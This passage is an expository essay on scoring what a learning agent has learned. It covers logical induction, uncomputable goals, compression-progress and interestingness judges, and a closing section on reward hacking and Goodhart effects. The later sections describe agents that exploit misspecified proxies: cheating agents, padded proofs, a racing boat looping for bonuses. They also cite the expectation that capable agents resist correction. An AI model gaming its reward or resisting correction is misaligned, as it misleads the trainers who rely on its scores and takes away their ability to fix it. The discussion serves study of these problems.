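*worth* = sum over days *i* up to *n*, and over sentences φ, of *s*ᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

where *s*ᵢ(φ) is the number of shares bought on day *i* (negative if the trader sold them) and Pᵢ(φ) is the price. W is a plausible world, which means a way of marking every sentence true or false that respects words like "and" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if it is false. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. The logical induction criterion says that no polynomial-time trader may exploit the market. A reasoner that satisfies it is called a logical inductor.

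Suppose each day the market opens betting on whether a new digit of pi is a 7, and the theorem prover will take years to reach that digit. If the price is always 30 cents, a trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem prover settles that digit, then sell a share in the newest digit. The trader has to pay out $1 about one time in ten, so it earns an average of 20 cents a bet. Because its profits grow without limit, the market fails the test.

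The trader has to wait between bets because of the limit on its losses. If it sold a share every day, there would be a plausible world in which all the unsettled digits were 7s, and it would lose 70 cents on each share.

If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying shares instead. The price of the newest share must therefore approach 10 cents if no fast method can predict the digits. If one exists, some trader will use it, and prices will have to adjust to its predictions. Once the theorem prover reaches a digit, the price of its share moves toward zero or $1.

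### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Each day, it considers more strategies from a list of trading strategies, combines their orders into those of a single large trader, and looks for prices at which this trader has no reason to buy or sell.

Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true whenever its price is below 50 cents, so a trader should buy it then and sell it at any other price. The rules avoid this problem by requiring orders to change continuously as the price changes. A trader that buys ten shares at 40 cents and sells ten at 60 must then have some price in between at which it does neither.

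Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For any single input, the theorem prover can eventually confirm it by running the program, though this may take centuries. If each day brings the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on a new input, the criterion implies that a logical inductor will learn to give that day's claim a probability close to 1 long before the program finishes. It will also learn that the probabilities of the three outputs should add up to 1, even while it gives none of them a probability close to 1.

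Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could check it.

A further theorem concerns feedback directly. Let Pᵢ be the probability that the inductor gives to the *i*th sentence on day *i*, and let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. If the outcome of each prediction can be worked out in polynomial time before the next one is due, the average error

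(1/*n*) · sum over *i* up to *n* of (Pᵢ − *t*ᵢ)

approaches zero. The errors can still be large, but they cancel out.

Without this feedback, a good reasoner can have a terrible record. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of pi determines whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. The reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But if a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, nearly all the sentences it has given 50% so far will be true. A trainer who judged the reasoner by this record would wrongly conclude that it was too cautious.

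### Estimates for questions without an answer

An evaluation that never finishes may depend on sentences that nobody can prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would predict whether a sentence is provable. Logical induction values shares in every plausible world, so a sentence and its negation can both have positive probabilities that add up to 1.

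The criterion can therefore restrict prices even when a share never pays out. Suppose neither of two sentences is provable, but the theorem prover will eventually prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. After the proof, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it.

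A trainer could use this to score compression. Let *X* be the fraction of a file's length that its shortest program saves, or zero if the program is no shorter than the file. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of such a quantity, using *k* equal steps, as

E(*X*) = (1/*k*) · sum over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1 of P(*X* > *i*/*k*).

Suppose there are four steps, and the inductor gives probabilities of 100%, 60%, 30% and 10% that the saving is above zero, a quarter, a half and three quarters of the file. The expected saving is then (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4, or half the file. The trainer could compare this with what an agent has already saved to estimate how much the agent still has to learn.

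The estimate would converge, but not always to the truth. If a program half the length of the file exists, the theorem prover will eventually find it, and the inductor's probability that one exists will approach 1. For a long file of coin flips there is almost certainly no such program, but by Chaitin's theorem this cannot be proved from the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor's probability for a sentence stays above zero in the limit unless the axioms refute the sentence. So the inductor will always assign some probability, possibly tiny, to the existence of a short program for the coin flips.

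The greater practical difficulty is that the theorems guarantee only that the probabilities become accurate eventually, without giving a useful date. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if you replaced all its probabilities on day 23 with zero. The same is true for any finite number of days, even the first billion, so the criterion alone doesn't guarantee that a trainer will ever see a good estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't choose which questions are worth its computing time, which is much of what an agent trying to learn has to do.

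### A button that must be pressed at some time

If a reasoner can have sensible beliefs about a computation it can't finish, perhaps an agent can also pursue a goal it can't evaluate. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued for this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). A utility function gives a number to each way the world could turn out. Demski disputes that a rational agent needs one that a program can compute from a complete description of the world.

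In his example, the agent gets 10 points if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A program could read through the agent's history and output 10 as soon as it found a press. But if the agent never presses the button, the program will read forever. The utility function is therefore uncomputable, even though the goal is easy to understand. As with a busy beaver machine, a finite record can prove that the agent has succeeded but not that it has failed.

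Demski suggests starting with expectations instead. The agent gives values to events it can think about, such as pressing the button this week, and never has to evaluate a complete history. He takes this approach from a set of axioms by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The main requirement is that the values fit together. If an event *E* can happen in two ways, *A* or *B*, but not both, its value must be the weighted average

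U(*E*) = [ P(*A*) · U(*A*) + P(*B*) · U(*B*) ] / [ P(*A*) + P(*B*) ].

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Each day without a press lowers the probability that it will ever press the button.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
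| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The agent presses the button immediately because doing so is worth 10. It makes the right decision with simple arithmetic, although no program can compute its utility function.

A reviewer of the post doubted that the arithmetic would usually be this easy. Suppose someone picks a random program at the beginning, and the button gets pressed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any sequence of events up to a given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Ω, so the expected value is 20Ω − 10. No program can compute that value, so replacing the utility function with expectations still leaves something uncomputable.

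Demski would let the agent use the estimates of a logical inductor, which must be coherent but need not be correct. Coherence is enough to answer the claim that an agent without a computable utility function can't make consistent choices. It is less helpful to a trainer, who also wants the estimates to be accurate.

The reviewer also questioned whether anyone needs such goals, and pointed out that an agent with one may have no best course of action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent earns 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button on day *t*. Pressing on day 2 earns 0.5 and pressing on day 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more day before pressing always earns more, but an agent that always waits earns nothing. The paper excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which also rules out Demski's button.

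An agent told to learn as much as possible and then report its findings could face the same problem, because another day of study may always add something. A designer could avoid it by setting a deadline or by making later discoveries count for less. Demski is willing to give up the guarantee of a best action and instead try to limit how much the agent loses. He prefers not to rule out these goals in advance, because some human preferences may be like them.

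*Value Under Ignorance* also suggests a compromise, in which the agent values a history that breaks off early as if it had continued in the worst possible way. The agent can then approximate the value of its best policy from below, even if it can approximate its continuous utility function and its probabilities only from below. But its estimate may stay too low for an unknown length of time.

Demski acknowledges a more serious problem with his own proposal. If the agent gains by waiting, it could put off pressing the button forever while believing every day that it will eventually press it. Its beliefs would be coherent, because logical induction doesn't guarantee the right answer to questions such as whether a program will ever halt or whether an agent will ever stop procrastinating. He left open how to give the agent feedback that would prevent this mistake. In a later exchange with the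 reviewer, he argued that the standard would have to come from human judgement. A person who has watched the agent wait for a thousand days can't prove that it will never press the button, but can still tell it to press the button now.

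## Predicting and judging what is worth learning

A person can tell an agent when to stop waiting, but an agent exploring on its own must also choose what to study next, before it knows how much it will learn. Suppose it has a thousand unread books and time for ten. Compression progress, the number of bits that learning saves in describing the agent's data, would identify the best ten only after the agent had studied all thousand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore want a score that predicts how much the agent will learn. They point out that people often call a thing interesting because they feel there is more to learn about it.

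One could train a second model to predict the agent's progress, but this would probably be difficult. The right answer keeps changing, because a book stops being interesting once the agent has absorbed it. Training examples take a lot of work to collect, since finding out how much a book teaches may require studying it. And an agent that learns from many books at once can't easily tell which of them helped. The agent can still extrapolate from its past progress or ask a judge.

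### Breakthroughs and stagnation

To study extrapolation, Herrmann and Schmidhuber join the agent's compressed knowledge and a new object into one string. If the object is noise, it adds bits that no amount of computation can remove. If it has a pattern of its own, the agent can use the pattern to describe it in fewer bits. The most interesting objects also let the agent shorten its description of what it already knew. A table of tides might do this for an agent that has records of the moon's position, because the law of gravity helps to describe both.

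As the agent spends more computing time on the string, the shortest description it could have found drops at each breakthrough. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether the drops so far predict any more. They measure time in an unusual unit. A search has reached position *t* when it has run for BB(*t*) steps, where BB is the busy beaver function. If the last drop came at position *m*, the stagnation length is *t* − *m*, and

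chance of another drop ≈ 2^(−(*t* − *m*)).

Each extra bit of stagnation therefore halves the chance of another breakthrough, so an increase from 50 bits to 60 makes one about a thousand times less likely. The formula leaves out a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length, so it is more accurate about the trend than about the chance in any one case.

The result comes from counting strings. About 2^(*k* − *m*) strings have a final description of *k* bits and a last drop at position *m*, because *m* of the bits describe structure and the rest can vary freely. Suppose a drop at position 50 leaves a description of 1,000 bits. About 2⁹⁵⁰ such strings have no further drop. If the description drops by one more bit at position 60, it has 999 bits, 60 of which describe structure. Only about 2⁹³⁹ strings fit this case, so they are about two thousand times rarer.

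Counting is enough only if all strings of the same length are equally likely, as they would be if typed at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this assumption the length prior. The algorithmic prior uses Solomonoff's weights, and the speed prior also penalises long running times. The table compares the three priors for a search in which the current description is 900 bits longer than the position *t*. I calculated the numbers from their formulas.

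| Assumption about the data | Chance of another drop | Average saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length prior | halves with each bit of stagnation | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic prior | also halves, but is about 900 times higher | about 450 bits |
| Speed prior | practically zero | about 450 bits |

Under the length prior, large savings are rare because each extra bit saved halves the number of strings. Under the algorithmic prior, each extra bit saved also doubles a string's weight. The two effects cancel, so a saving of 800 bits is about as likely as a saving of one, and expected progress is about 200,000 times higher than under the length prior. The speed prior gives almost no weight to programs that run for as long as BB(*t*) steps, so under it the current description is effectively final.

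BB grows so fast that no real search lasts long enough to measure stagnation this way. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the chance of a breakthrough halves with every hour or day.

### Tests on small computers

To test whether recent progress is also a good sign over realistic timescales, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length on three simple systems, each of which can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can. They stopped each program after at most 100,000 steps.

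| System | How it computes | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | removes two symbols from the front of a word and adds others at the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | updates a ring of 512 cells, each from its own value and its neighbours' | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | follows a program written in seven one-character instructions | about 2.3 billion |

Often, several programs produced the same output and the shorter ones took longer, so the researchers could see how the length of the output's shortest description fell as they allowed more time. In all three systems, the average further reduction in length shrank toward zero as the time since the last reduction increased. It was largest under the algorithmic prior, as the theory predicts. Under the speed prior, it was larger than the theory predicts, especially for Rule 110, where programs need a warm-up period and none finishes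 very quickly.

These results are good evidence that the rule doesn't depend on impossible running times, but weaker evidence about real data. The longest Rule 110 programs had 25 bits and the longest Brainfuck programs had 11 instructions, which left little room for a long series of discoveries. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the rule to be too simple for subjects such as biology and the weather, where each discovery uncovers new puzzles. In such subjects, a long record of progress should count for something even after a pause, but they don't yet have a prior that captures this.

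The rule also doesn't account for whether the next discovery will matter. Yudkowsky's encryption device produces a breakthrough every time it displays a key, so an agent that always returns to the source of its most recent breakthrough would keep going back to the device.

### Learning to predict one's own progress

A practical agent can't run every program, but it can track which tasks it is getting better at. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to act in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, and a copy of the model to predict the agent's chance of success at any given goal. A goal consists of an instruction, such as "grow lion", and the objects available. Growing a lion requires other animals, which require plants, which require water.

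About 80% of the goals were impossible because something they required was missing, and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores. An agent that picked goals at random would waste most of its time. Testing the agent on every goal at regular intervals would show where it was improving, but with 25,000 goals this takes far too long. Recording results only for the goals it has practised would not show that learning to grow one plant helps with another. MAGELLAN's predictor learns which goals are similar, so the result of one goal changes its predictions for many others.

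The score for a goal *g* is

progress(*g*) = | C_now(*g*) − C_earlier(*g*) |,

where C_now is the predictor's current estimate of the chance of success and C_earlier is the estimate from an older saved copy of the predictor. If the estimate has risen from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.4. It is zero for a goal the agent has mastered and for one it never achieves. Because the formula ignores the sign, a skill that the agent is forgetting also scores highly, and the agent practises it again. The agent chooses goals in proportion to their scores, with some random choices mixed in.

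After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a 90% success rate in every category without help from experts. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 9 for the method with expert groups and 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN's error was 30 points for carnivores, the hardest category.

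When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, the agent using MAGELLAN carried on with similar new goals and did about as well as the one using expert groups. When they replaced the goals at a time when the agent wasn't improving at anything, the estimates of progress were all equally uninformative, because a score based on past progress can't identify a subject in which progress has yet to begin. In that case, the expert groups helped the agent find something new to learn.

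Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that methods like MAGELLAN rank goals by the size of recent progress. In their theory, the size of the latest progress hardly matters, but how recently it happened matters a great deal. The difference may be smaller in practice, because MAGELLAN compares two recent estimates and ignores earlier progress. Nobody has compared the two rules on the same tasks. Gaven and colleagues caution against generalising from a small model in a carefully controlled world. That world doesn't test whether a goal is worth learning, because any goal the agent can achieve counts as a success.

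### Asking what people would find interesting

An agent that chooses tasks by its own learning progress can spend a long time on tasks that are learnable but pointless. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. They use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, rather than trying to define this themselves, reasoning that the model was trained on a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

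OMNI first weights each task by the agent's learning progress. It then gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to predict which other tasks people would typically find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies its weight by 0.001. The agent practises tasks in proportion to their final weights, so it spends much time on a task only if it shows learning progress on that task and the model labels the task interesting.

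Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a game of gathering and crafting, with 15 tasks they considered interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never do. They also used BabyAI, a grid of rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". The table shows median results from ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

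| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter: all tasks learned | Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | BabyAI: tasks learned (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the judge (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The judge improved performance even across the full set of Crafter tasks, although it steered the agent away from most of them. An agent that learns to make a stone pickaxe probably also gets better at collecting wood. OMNI did nearly as well as a version in which an oracle supplied the correct judgements. It also outperformed learning progress alone when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks, or the same task under another name.

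However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and their prompt included examples of how to choose. The near-tie with the oracle shows that a language model can identify "collect seven wood" as a minor variation, but not that it can pick which of two quite different skills is more worth learning.

In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks than agents given randomly generated ones, although this was a weak comparison because many of the random tasks were too difficult. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second judgement by comparing each new task with the most similar ones in its archive of past tasks, since the whole archive is too long for a model's context.

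Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, object that this method relies on what a human would want to learn next, which may not be what a machine can learn most from, because machines have different architectures and have already learned different things. A language model also has no special insight into which patterns it is close to discovering, and human taste may be a poor guide in subjects that people haven't explored.

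Part of the objection doesn't apply to OMNI, which measures learnability separately and uses the judge only to choose among tasks on which the agent is improving. Whether the rest applies depends on what the learning is for. If the significance of knowledge depends on people's interests, as Kitcher argued, the designer needs a model of those interests. If the aim is a system that improves itself in directions people haven't thought of, the judge may discard the best tasks because they look boring to people.

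### Learned taste in mathematics

In mathematics, the value of a result is unusually easy to separate from its correctness. A proof-checking program such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms. It can do this for a great theorem or for the fact that 7,351 + 2 = 7,353, so someone or something else has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to have a program learn this kind of judgement. Their program FERMAT starts with a few definitions and builds new ones, for example by combining two of them or fixing one of the variables. It can also state conjectures and pass them to an automatic prover. The number of possible definitions grows very quickly, so the program needs a measure of which ones to develop.

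The researchers had a language model write such measures as short computer programs, then repeatedly improve the best ones. To score a measure, they let it guide FERMAT for a minute at a time and counted how many of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book FERMAT rediscovered. Their method, EvoAbstract, also saves useful pieces of successful programs for reuse.

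| Measure guiding the search, starting from basic arithmetic | Items rediscovered on average |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.4 |
| Measures written by GPT-4o in one attempt | 6.5 |
| Best of 64 such measures | 9.5 |
| "Prefer definitions built in few steps" | 8.6 |
| Repeated improvement without reuse | 22.4 |
| Repeated improvement with reuse (EvoAbstract) | 24.0 |

On average, GPT-4o's measures did worse than a simple preference for short constructions, although they sounded sophisticated. They tended to favour definitions with many construction steps and many connections, which led the search away from the textbook. Repeated feedback more than doubled the score of the best one-attempt measure. Reusing pieces helped only slightly in this setting and made the final results worse in the other two tested.

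The best measures still overvalued the idea of equality, so the program produced many empty or redundant statements. It also rediscovered few of the conjectures on the list. It found prime numbers, but by then it had accumulated so many other definitions that it could hardly use the primes. The feedback gives one point for each item in the book and none for anything else, so a discovery that isn't in the book would score the same as a useless definition.

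### Comparing models with mathematicians

A better test of a judge would compare its judgements with those of mathematicians. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares people's and language models' judgements of how interesting mathematical problems are. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) looks instead at what mathematicians single out in their work. Mathlib, the main library of proofs for Lean, records this in several ways. Contributors mark 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files, curated lists link to others, and 1,684 are named in their descriptions, such as Fermat's little theorem.

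Gangloff tried to predict these choices from measurable features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof and the number of earlier results it builds on. He compared the predictions with ratings from a language model that was given each theorem's statement but not its name. Each score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a theorem mathematicians singled out above one from the same area that they didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

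| Method | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Known by a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once it is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

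Adding information about later use to the other features didn't improve the predictions at all. This is encouraging for an exploring agent, which has to decide whether a theorem matters before anyone has used it. When the language model was also given the proof, its predictions were about as good as those from the features, and better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on those lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results presented as landmarks in teaching and surveys.

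The taste is also largely shared. A single set of weights for the features kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted to each kind of record. Giving algebra, probability and other areas their own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual authors had stable but small preferences of their own. The common weights favour theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements and rest on a deep chain of earlier results from several areas. An agent rewarded for these features could raise its score by padding its proofs.

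The predictions are weaker outside formal libraries. Gangloff also looked at which theorems appear in the introductions of 20,144 ordinary papers. The language model scored 0.669, while features of the statements alone scored 0.529. Both the model and the full set of features did better on papers that appeared after the models' release than on older papers, so the results weren't simply due to memorisation of famous theorems.

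The judges had much more trouble with the choices that an agent writing its own mathematics would face most often. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, for instance by restricting a theorem to a special case. After he removed the trivial variants, the judge picked out the real theorem in 45% of the groups, against 26% for guessing. The features reached 62%, but mainly because of the text that comes before the theorem in its file. People had written that text to lead up to the theorem, so it gave away the answer. Without it, the features did only slightly better than chance, and training on one type of variant didn't carry over to others.

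Definitions were also difficult to judge. The language model scored only 0.549 at identifying the ones that contributors had marked as important, barely better than guessing. The features scored 0.609, and later use was the best predictor at 0.677. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content, but value definitions for what they make possible. An agent can therefore get useful early feedback on a theorem, but may have to keep a new definition for a while to find out what it is good for.

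All of this measures what mathematicians put at the centre of their papers and libraries. Gangloff acknowledges that they may do so for other reasons, such as teaching, and that asking experts to rate pairs of theorems would be a useful check.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, many on long-standing open problems. They include a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

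Much of the work was still unchecked when the reactions began. By 8 October, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three over a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). OpenAI said that it had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 in Lean. People still have to judge whether the formal statements match the original problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed this. If someone mistranslates Goldbach's conjecture as a claim about one even number instead of all of them, Lean will accept a proof of the easy claim.

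OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, so it didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking. OpenAI then decided which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Leech and colleagues report claimed solutions to 372 of the 4,000 problems, but this isn't quite a success rate if OpenAI left out results it considered minor. They also report apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. So the evidence that these results matter comes partly from the company that produced them and partly from other models.

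Some mathematicians judged the importance of the result on the zeta function without a ranking. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that, for a human, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". He was judging how important the result is if it is correct, and the independent group of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted on the release hasn't endorsed the findings. Mathematicians had also agreed long before that the Riemann hypothesis was important. A theorem about a question that nobody had asked would be harder to judge.

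The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes mathematicians as split between excitement and alarm. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations in some manuscripts, as well as results that others had already obtained. It also describes a more basic complaint that solutions without clear working do little good because mathematicians can't build on them. Critics add that these solutions haven't opened up new areas of mathematics.

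This complaint is close to Dellsén's view that scientists make progress when they understand more, rather than merely collect facts. It is probably too early to apply the complaint to the whole collection. Mathematicians can study a correct proof for years and find ideas in it that its author never pointed out, and once they know a conjecture is true, they can stop looking for a counterexample. The claim about new areas is especially hard to assess within days, because new areas depend on new concepts, and Gangloff's results suggest that people discover the value of a concept by using it.

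More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal had already warned, in the open letter "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", that the race to solve famous problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said after the release that it seemed to have wiped out the whole research programmes of some people early in their careers. An open problem gives people a reason to develop new methods and train students, and some of that value disappears when a machine supplies the answer. A judge that scores only finished theorems would miss this loss, even if it accurately predicted which theorems mathematicians admire.

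## What optimisation does to an approximate evaluation

A program that evaluates theorems can mislead a trainer in two ways. It may predict mathematicians' admiration badly, or it may predict it well when the trainer wanted something else, such as results that other people can build on. Any proxy can likewise be inaccurate, meaning that it estimates the right evaluation function poorly, or misspecified, meaning that it estimates the wrong function, perhaps perfectly.

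More data or computing time reduces inaccuracy but does not correct misspecification. An upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity is an inaccurate estimate, and a longer search improves it. Compression progress is misspecified if the trainer wants valuable knowledge, and an agent with an encryption device will earn reward no matter how accurately the trainer counts the bits. A system that searches for high scores makes both errors matter more, because it finds the cases that the proxy scores too highly.

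### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a trainer wants to pick the agent that has learned the most (the numbers are invented). The agents' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them lie between 40 and 60. The trainer sees only a score, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation *e*. Among agents with a score of *s*,

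average true value = 50 + (*s* − 50) · 10² / (10² + *e*²).

If *e* is also 10, the fraction is one half, so on average half of the amount by which any agent's score exceeds the mean is error. The middle columns of the table show the results when the trainer picks the highest-scoring agent.

| Number of agents | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if one agent in 1,000 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
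| 10 | 72 | 61 | 60 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 77 | almost 0 |

If the errors are only random, a larger pool still gives the trainer a better agent, though the score exaggerates the improvement. If the trainer halves the error, the highest-scoring of 100 agents will be worth about 72 points, nearly as much as the highest-scoring of 1,000 with the original error.

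The last column adds a misspecified case, in which one agent in 1,000 has learned nothing but has found a trick that earns it a score of 200. A trainer who picks from ten agents will rarely encounter the trick, but one who picks from 10,000 will almost always choose an agent that uses it. Removing all the random error would help little, because the winner among 1,000 agents would be worth only about 30 points instead of 27.

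### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe no matter how a system optimises them. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. In other words, a change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

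In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever one choice of rooms scores higher on it than another, that choice is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

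The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen with a probability of 90% each, it earns 0.9 points on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both, so the proxy favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same reward. The result still holds when only policies that come close to maximising the proxy are considered. But if the agent has to pick from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that meets neither condition.

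Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and any computable proxy for it ranks some pairs of strings wrongly. A program that ranked every pair correctly could also find the most complex string of each length, and Berry's argument shows that no program can do this.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, whereas most scores for learning depend on what the agent already knows. Its definition of "unhackable" is also very strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if the robot could earn less of it by solving climate change, though that is no cause for worry. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and think future work should study how likely a system is to find the bad policies.

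### Why training misses its objective

Even a perfect objective doesn't guarantee a system that satisfies it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard division of a trained model's excess loss:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Suppose the best possible predictor would have a loss of 2.0 bits on new data (the numbers are invented). The best network of the chosen size has a loss of 2.1, so the approximation error is 0.1. The network that best fits the limited training data has a loss of 2.3 on new data, which adds an estimation error of 0.2. Training stops before finding that network, at a loss of 2.4, which adds an optimisation error of 0.1.

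The last of these errors can be negative, although Maier and colleagues say that none of them can. A network whose training is stopped early may memorise fewer quirks of its data and reach 2.25, which is better than the network that fits the data best. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the total error can't be negative and is hardly ever zero in practice.

Missing an objective slightly is not dangerous in itself. An image classifier that gets one photograph in a thousand wrong may still be very useful. Maier and colleagues connect such small errors to serious harm through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In a familiar example, a boat in a racing game learned to go in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race.

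Recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which Maier and colleagues rely on, asks when this happens. It looks at the discrepancy

ξ = *proxy* − *true value*

among the candidates with the highest proxy scores. If extreme true values are more common than extreme discrepancies, optimisation stays useful. As extreme discrepancies become more common, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm, in the worst case without limit. The cheating agents are an example, since a score of 200 would practically never occur if the errors followed the bell curve.

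Maier and colleagues argue that harmful optimisation is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves out many things that can go badly wrong. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, since this would require knowing the true value. But the mathematical results cover only certain families of distributions, and not knowing how often extreme discrepancies occur is not evidence that they are common. The case for stopping early is stronger if the harm is irreversible. Maier and colleagues think it would be, because they expect capable agents to resist correction.

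This argument does not cover cases where a system changes the data that will later determine its score, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. An agent that chooses what to study does this constantly.

### Optimising against a reward model

Engineers who train language models on human preferences can't ask a person about every answer, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimise the language model against those predictions. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people so that they would know the true score. As the language model moved away from its original behaviour, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then fell. They also varied the amount of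 preference data, but found no clean rule for its effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. They treat the problem as choosing among many answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

*gain* ≤ σ · √(2 · min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))).

*K* is the distance from the original behaviour, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence with natural logarithms. *M* is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

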